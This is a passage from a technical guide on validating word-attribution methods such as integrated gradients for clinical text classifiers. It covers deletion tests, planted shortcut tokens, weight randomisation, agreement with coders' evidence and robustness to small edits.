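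Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that, for a smooth model, any method that meets the standard axioms gives each word an attribution equal to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder whose possible size grows with the model's curvature. In the three-word note, the gradient part is 0, 0 and 0.1, the same as single-word deletion gives. The remainder is 0.45, 0.45 and 0, and it exists only because the two cancer words interact. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the completeness axiom is too restrictive and propose building attributions from very simple functions instead. That is a reasonable line of research, but a hospital can also keep integrated gradients and investigate the remainder.

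### The charge of circularity

If integrated gradients and deletion measure different things, using one to grade the other looks suspect. When a deletion test removes one word, the fall in output is that word's score under single-word deletion. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the test measures how similar an attribution method is to deletion, and that a high result is not evidence of faithfulness.

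To demonstrate the problem, Ju and colleagues tested three methods on a BERT classifier of film reviews: single-word deletion; the marginalisation method of Kim and colleagues, which averages over likely replacements; and HEDGE, which scores a span of text by padding everything else. Ju and colleagues then changed how the test altered the text. Higher values are better in every column.

| Attribution method | Test deletes top words | Test replaces top words with likely ones | Test pads low-ranked words |
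| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-word deletion | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marginalisation | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method outscored the others on the test that most resembled it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using such tests to compare attribution methods. Their experiment didn't include integrated gradients, but other results in this literature fit the pattern. For example, Yeh and colleagues proved that no method can beat single-word deletion on a test of infidelity that changes one feature at a time.

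The objection is weaker against cumulative deletion, which removes combinations of words that single-word deletion does not. In the three-word note, the order from integrated gradients scores better on cumulative deletion than the order from single-word deletion does, so the test measures more than similarity to single-word deletion.

The reversals in the table are also less serious than they first appear. HEDGE came last whether the test deleted the top words or replaced them, and it came first only when the test kept the top words and padded the rest. Keeping the top words is closer to a test of sufficiency, so we would expect a different winner. The other reversal, between single-word deletion and marginalisation, depends on a difference of 0.013 in the second column.

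The output on a shortened note shows how the classifier behaves, regardless of how the words were chosen. If a report claims that the prediction depends on "mets", running the model without "mets" is a fair test of that claim and is not circular. The reasoning becomes circular when someone concludes that the method that wins one deletion test is the most faithful in general. Ju and colleagues are right about that, and their experiment is a good reason to repeat any comparison with a second way of altering the text.

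### From a disagreement to the next test

More than one cause can affect the same note, so the middle column gives only the likeliest.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A word has a high score from integrated gradients, but deleting it alone changes nothing | Another word or mention carries the same information | Delete the word together with its suspected duplicate, then delete all mentions |
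| Single-word deletion scores add up to far more than the total change in output | The model needs several words together | Delete the words in pairs and calculate b |
| The methods give opposite signs to many words, including fillers | The baseline input differs from the replacement | Use the same token for both |
| Scores are large in logits, but no deletion moves the probability | The model is nearly certain | Repeat the deletions and measure logits |
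| All scores are small and the deletion curve starts flat | Many words contribute a little each | Delete whole sentences |
| A negated finding has a positive score, but deleting it changes nothing | The negation cancels the finding | Delete the whole phrase, then only the negation |
| Deleting the top words together changes nothing, but deleting each alone does | Supporting and opposing words cancel | Delete the two groups separately |
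| Integrated gradients gives a word a score near zero, but deleting it changes the output | The word's effect changes direction along the path | Add the word to an otherwise blank note and compare the effect with its deletion from the full note |
| Both methods pick the same top words in a different order | The scores are nearly tied | Double the number of steps and compare the sets of top words |

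## Checks that can settle a disagreement

Deleting words in pairs or deleting whole sentences can explain many disagreements between integrated gradients and deletion, but it won't convince anyone who distrusts deletion. Other checks compare the scores with something the team knows independently. The team can plant a cue in the training data, scramble the model's weights, collect evidence from professional coders, or reword the note slightly.

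### Planted shortcuts

Nobody knows the correct ranking of words for an ordinary classifier. Bastings and colleagues got around this by teaching classifiers a rule of their own. They copied examples from a real dataset, inserted tokens that occur nowhere else in it, and let those tokens alone decide each copy's label. The copies made the dataset 20% larger. They tried three kinds of rule:

- One token decides the label.
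- One token decides the label, but only if a second token is also present.
- Two tokens decide the label by their order.

For the two-token rules, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither token was informative or unusual on its own.

They then verified that the model had learned the rule. BERT classified at least 99.7% of the synthetic test examples correctly in every version, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance level. The inserted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions, and a faithful method should rank them first. They scored each method by precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that were inserted, counting only the top token for a one-token rule and the top two for the others.

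The table gives BERT's results. The three numbers in each cell are for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair.

| Method and settings | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Toxic comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients, logit, MASK baseline | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 | 0.69, 0.50, 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, zero baseline | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
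| Integrated gradients, logit, PAD baseline | 0.79, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.28, 0.47, 0.27 | 0.36, 0.46, 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, probability, MASK baseline | 0.48, 0.48, 0.56 | 0.80, 0.47, 0.48 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.29 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 |
| Plain gradient, norm | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |

Even with its best settings, integrated gradients averaged only 0.65 over the nine cases, compared with 0.98 for the norm of the plain gradient. On an LSTM, integrated gradients did better than the gradient norm. With a zero baseline, it scored between 0.67 and 1.00 on logits, while the gradient norm found only about half of the planted tokens under the two-token rules. How well a method performs on one kind of network therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it performs on another.

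Settings mattered as much as the method. Changing the baseline from MASK to PAD lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.28 on long reviews with a single planted token. Explaining the probability instead of the logit usually made integrated gradients worse. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped. The plain gradient was just as sensitive to the method of combining the 768 numbers per token into one score. Averaging the signed numbers instead of taking their norm cut its precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.

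Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine cases. This is probably because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size right after the embedding step, so shrinking the vector towards zero changes little until the very end of the path. This is a reason not to rely on a zero baseline alone for BERT, even though zeros did slightly better than MASK in Aghababaei and colleagues' deletion tests on a RoBERTa model.

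The result is strong evidence against trusting integrated gradients to find a simple shortcut in BERT. But the test is easy for the plain gradient, because each planted token appears only once, with no duplicate like "mets" beside "metastases". The norm also has no sign, and each figure comes from a single training run.

A hospital could compare the two methods by training a classifier on a shortcut it planted itself. Suppose a team copies 2,000 of its 10,000 past MRI orders, inserts the invented phrase "Northside referral" at a random place in each copy, and labels all the copies with the "metastases" protocol. It also adds "Northside" or "referral" alone to some ordinary orders without changing their labels. After training, the team adds the full phrase to test orders for other protocols. The new classifier should choose metastases nearly every time, while a classifier trained without the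 copies should rarely do so. The team then counts how often integrated gradients and single-word deletion each rank both words of the phrase highest.

Two variants would test the causes of disagreement described in the previous section. In the first, the phrase appears twice in an order, so integrated gradients should assign importance to both mentions, while single-word deletion should assign it to neither. In the second, the phrase counts only when the order also contains "ED" (emergency department), so a good method should rank all three words highly.

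This check can help a team choose a method and its settings, but it can't show whether "mets" mattered in a particular order, because the classifier with the planted phrase isn't the one in use. The planted phrase also decides the label every time, while a real template phrase may go with one protocol in only 80% of orders, so a method that finds the planted phrase could still miss the real one.

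### Scrambled weights

An easier check, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2018, replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers. The team scores the same note with the trained and randomized models and compares the word rankings. If the rankings are nearly the same, the scores can't reflect what the model learned. Software that highlighted every term in a medical dictionary would fail this check, even if its highlights looked sensible to a clinician.

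If two rankings are unrelated, on average a quarter of the words in the top quarter of one will also be in the top quarter of the other. The comparison should use rankings rather than the size of the scores, because a random model's output may barely differ between the note and the baseline input, and completeness would then make the scores sum to nearly zero.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, applied the check to BERT-type models. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues repeated it for tokens and whole sentences on twelve combinations of model and dataset, including medical text. With SHAP, sentence scores separated the trained model from the untrained one better than token scores in ten of the twelve. Both exceptions were RoBERTa models, one on film reviews and one on the medical data. For BERT on film reviews,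 the trained and untrained models typically had no sentences in common among their top-scoring quarter.

Integrated gradients showed the opposite pattern. Sentence scores separated the two models less well than token scores did. Sentence length may be one reason, because a longer sentence has more token scores to add up, whatever the model's weights. A hospital that shows clinicians highlighted sentences should run the check on sentence scores, even if the token scores have already passed.

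A stricter version compares the finished classifier's word scores with those from the same encoder before fine-tuning, with a random last layer added. If "metastases" and "headache" keep their ranks, the scores probably reflect the encoder's general language training rather than what it learned from the hospital's orders.

Passing this check proves little, because any score that depends on the model's weights, even a wrong one, will change when the weights do. Single-word deletion and integrated gradients should both pass on most classifiers, so the check seldom shows which of them is right about a word. It is most useful for catching mistakes, such as software that loaded the wrong version of the model.

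### Evidence from medical coders

Medical coders read a patient's records and assign the codes for billing. For *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), professional coders highlighted the text that justified each code in 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III. One team could stop once it had marked sufficient evidence for a code. A second team, which codes doctors' fees, marked all the evidence in 52 of the stays. The first team averaged 13 highlights per stay and the second 107.

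Two coders from each team independently marked the same three charts. Their initial agreement was 0.53 for sufficient evidence and 0.24 for complete evidence, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.97 and 0.96 after discussion. Some of the early disagreement arose because two coders had marked the same finding in different places. For the same reason, an attribution method scores lower if it highlights the second mention of "hypertension" when the coder marked only the first.

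*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) compares attribution methods with these highlights on 61 discharge summaries. The classifier is a RoBERTa encoder with a final attention layer that weights the tokens separately for each diagnosis code. The researchers trained it ten times in the ordinary way and ten times with an added objective that pushed the final attention weights towards the coders' evidence. The table shows the average F1 score, in per cent, for the overlap between each method's highlights and the coders'.

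| Method | Ordinary training | Training on marked evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 36.6 | 42.2 |
| Gradient times input | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 43.0 |

Integrated gradients matched the coders no better than gradient times input, which takes only one gradient calculation. After ordinary training, the five tokens that integrated gradients scored highest for a code included 37% of the tokens that the coders had marked. The figure was 45% for AttInGrad, the team's own method, which multiplies each token's attention weight by the norm of its gradient times input.

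The second column shows why agreement with coders is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Training on marked evidence raised the score for attention by 5.6 points but hardly changed the scores for the three gradient methods. If the classifier had started to use more of the words that coders use, those scores should have risen too. Edin and colleagues suggest that the training mainly corrected faults in attention as an explanation and left the model's reasoning largely unchanged.

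Attention also varied more between training runs. In some runs it gave high scores to brackets, asterisks and line breaks. Such tokens make up 32.2% of the test text but only 5.8% of the marked evidence. Runs with more of them among the top five tokens had lower F1 scores and lower comprehensiveness, so in this case the less plausible explanations were also less faithful. In the deletion tests, AttInGrad had higher comprehensiveness than gradient times input but slightly worse sufficiency. The main article doesn't give deletion results for integrated gradients, so we can't tell whether that method, which matched the coders poorly, was also unfaithful to the model.

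In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at AttInGrad's highlights on the same test summaries. With the better of two models, the highlights included at least one correct token in about 80% of cases. When there was no overlap, about half of the highlights still had the same meaning as the coder's evidence. Strict matching therefore understates how useful the highlights would be to a coder. AttInGrad failed on "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which the tokenizer splits into nine pieces when it is in capitals.

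Some highlights were drug names, such as "acyclovir" for shingles. A coder may reject these as evidence because a prescription doesn't establish the diagnosis, so a faithful method would score lower if the classifier used the drug name. The scoring also includes codes that the classifier missed. The better model failed to predict the right code in 212 of the 586 cases, yet a method could get a full score on those cases by highlighting evidence that wasn't enough for the model to predict the code.

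The same limit applies to the radiologists' ratings in the studies by Talebi et al. and Rietberg et al. Marked evidence is still useful to coders, who have to find the supporting text before they accept a suggested code. It can also make deletion tests more informative. If a high-scoring word lies outside the evidence and deleting it lowers the output, the team may have found a shortcut. If the team deletes all the marked evidence for a code and the probability stays high, the classifier must be using something else. This second test requires complete evidence, because deleting only sufficient evidence leaves other mentions of the diagnosis in the note.

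### Small edits that change the scores

If a physician writes "possible mets" instead of "rule out mets" and the prediction stays the same, a reader would expect similar highlights. *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) searches for edits that violate this expectation. The search starts with the words that most affect the importance scores and gets several substitutes for each from a language model trained on similar text. It keeps the substitute that changes the scores most without changing the predicted class or set of codes. The search could alter up to 5% of the words, or 0.5% in long discharge summaries (about 12 words in a summary of average length).

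They measured the change with cosine similarity, which is 1 if the pattern of scores stays the same, 0 if the two patterns are unrelated, and −1 if every score changes sign. The table shows the results for normally trained classifiers.

| Method | Cancer research abstracts | Drug reviews | MIMIC-III discharge summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Plain gradient | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
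| Attention weights | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

In a review of the antidepressant Zoloft, changing "happier" to "anything" in the phrase "much better or happier" gave a similarity of −0.32. The probability of the predicted rating stayed at 1.0.

These numbers are bad for integrated gradients, but the comparison favors attention. Attention weights can't be negative, and even two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Signed scores don't have this built-in similarity. The search is also designed to find the worst edit, not a typical one. When Naylor and colleagues replaced tokens at random in admission notes, integrated gradients was more stable than the plain gradient.

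Some of the edits also change the meaning. In one review of a diabetes drug, the edits included changing "maximum dosage" to "recommended dosage", yet the automatic measure still rated the two texts as identical in meaning. A clinician would disagree, and the change in importance scores may have been justified.

An edit that preserves meaning and output can change a faithful explanation. In the three-word note, replacing "mets" with a neutral word leaves the output at 1 because "metastases" remains. The integrated gradients score of "metastases" rises from 0.45 to 0.90, and its deletion score from 0 to 0.9. The cosine similarity between the old and new scores is 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.11 for single-word deletion. Both methods correctly describe the model before and after the edit. An unstable explanation is therefore a reason to look for redundant words before rejecting the method.

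Training can make the scores more stable. Ivankay and colleagues added the edited texts to training and penalised changes in the integrated gradients scores. The similarity rose to 0.65 on cancer abstracts and 0.86 on drug reviews. The F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.73 on the abstracts but rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on the reviews. They didn't test whether the scores also became more faithful, which stability doesn't guarantee.

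For a hospital, ordinary edits are a better test than worst-case ones. The team can spell out abbreviations, correct typing errors or swap two items in a list, then check whether the same findings stay at the top of the ranking. If they don't, a clinician shouldn't rely much on the exact order of the highlighted words, even if a deletion test supports the ranking for the original note.

### Which check for which doubt

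| Doubt | Check | What the team needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could this method, with these settings, find a shortcut in our kind of model? | Planted shortcut | Training data and computing time to train at least one more classifier |
| Do the scores depend on what the model learned? | Scrambled weights | Access to the weights and a second set of scores for a sample of notes |
| Will the highlights help a coder or clinician? | Marked evidence | Experts' time; MDACE took four coders two months |
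| Would the highlights survive a small change in wording? | Ordinary edits | A clinician to approve the edits and a new set of scores for each one |

Scrambling the weights is the natural first check because it takes little computation and a failure makes the other checks unnecessary. The worst-case search takes much more computation than ordinary edits. In a 400-word note, changing 20 words with five candidates each can require 100 new sets of scores, or 5,000 gradient calculations at 50 steps per set. The special training takes even more, and Ivankay and colleagues used four high-end graphics processors for their models.

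A hospital that buys a closed classifier can edit notes and compare the vendor's highlights with its own coders' evidence. It usually can't scramble the model's weights or retrain it with a planted shortcut, so it would have to ask the vendor to run those checks and share the results.
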